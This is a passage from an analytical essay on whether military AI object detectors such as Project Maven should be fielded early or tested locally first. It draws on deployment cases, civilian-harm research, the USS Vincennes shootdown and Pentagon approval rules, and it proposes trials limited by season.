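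The best evidence for fielding early is Maven's history. Its reported scores rose after engineers adapted it to local images, both in its first trial and in Ukraine. A longer test period would have kept it out of the Somali raid in which it found someone the analysts had missed. Real missions also supply footage, corrections from analysts and enemy behaviour that a test range can't fully reproduce.

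But Maven's history also supports testing first. The operators in Somalia stopped using the software, so the project lost some of the feedback it needed by releasing it early. And the models trained in the Philippines still failed in Ukraine.

Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so caution did not seem to make them less effective. She also recalls the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the label despite data that contradicted it.

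These facts show that wrong labels can be deadly, but not that longer testing of detectors would have prevented the deaths in Afghanistan. People presumably made most of the mistakes there, and a good detector might have avoided some of them. Crootof makes a stronger point about the people who are supposed to catch errors. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and she writes that it has since eliminated their positions. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that its new targeting doctrine puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm, but doctrine is a poor substitute for staff who can check a target, especially if the detector is new to the region.

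Neither side seems to have compared units that received a detector before local testing with units that received the same detector afterward. Without such a comparison, the choice should depend on the consequences of an error. An early version is easier to justify when it gives analysts extra places to look, because a false box then mostly wastes their time. It is much harder to justify when a crew uses the boxes to choose targets or treats an area without boxes as empty.

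Under the memo, if one service has already cleared a counter-drone system or accepted a test result, other services facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up their own approval. A service also can't repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules avoid needless paperwork when conditions match, but an object detector can face the same threat against a completely different background. If officials don't count new terrain as a material change, they could clear a detector for a jungle based on results from a desert.

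The hidden trial described earlier would let a unit collect local data without relying on an unproven detector. Directive 3000.09 seems to allow this, because the directive defines fielding as operational use and excludes testing and experiments. The smaller test plan from the previous section needs about 33 hours of flying. A unit could finish in a week or two if all the test conditions occurred in that time, but it can't film wet-season conditions during the dry season. An interim approval could therefore be limited to the dry season and expire before the rains.
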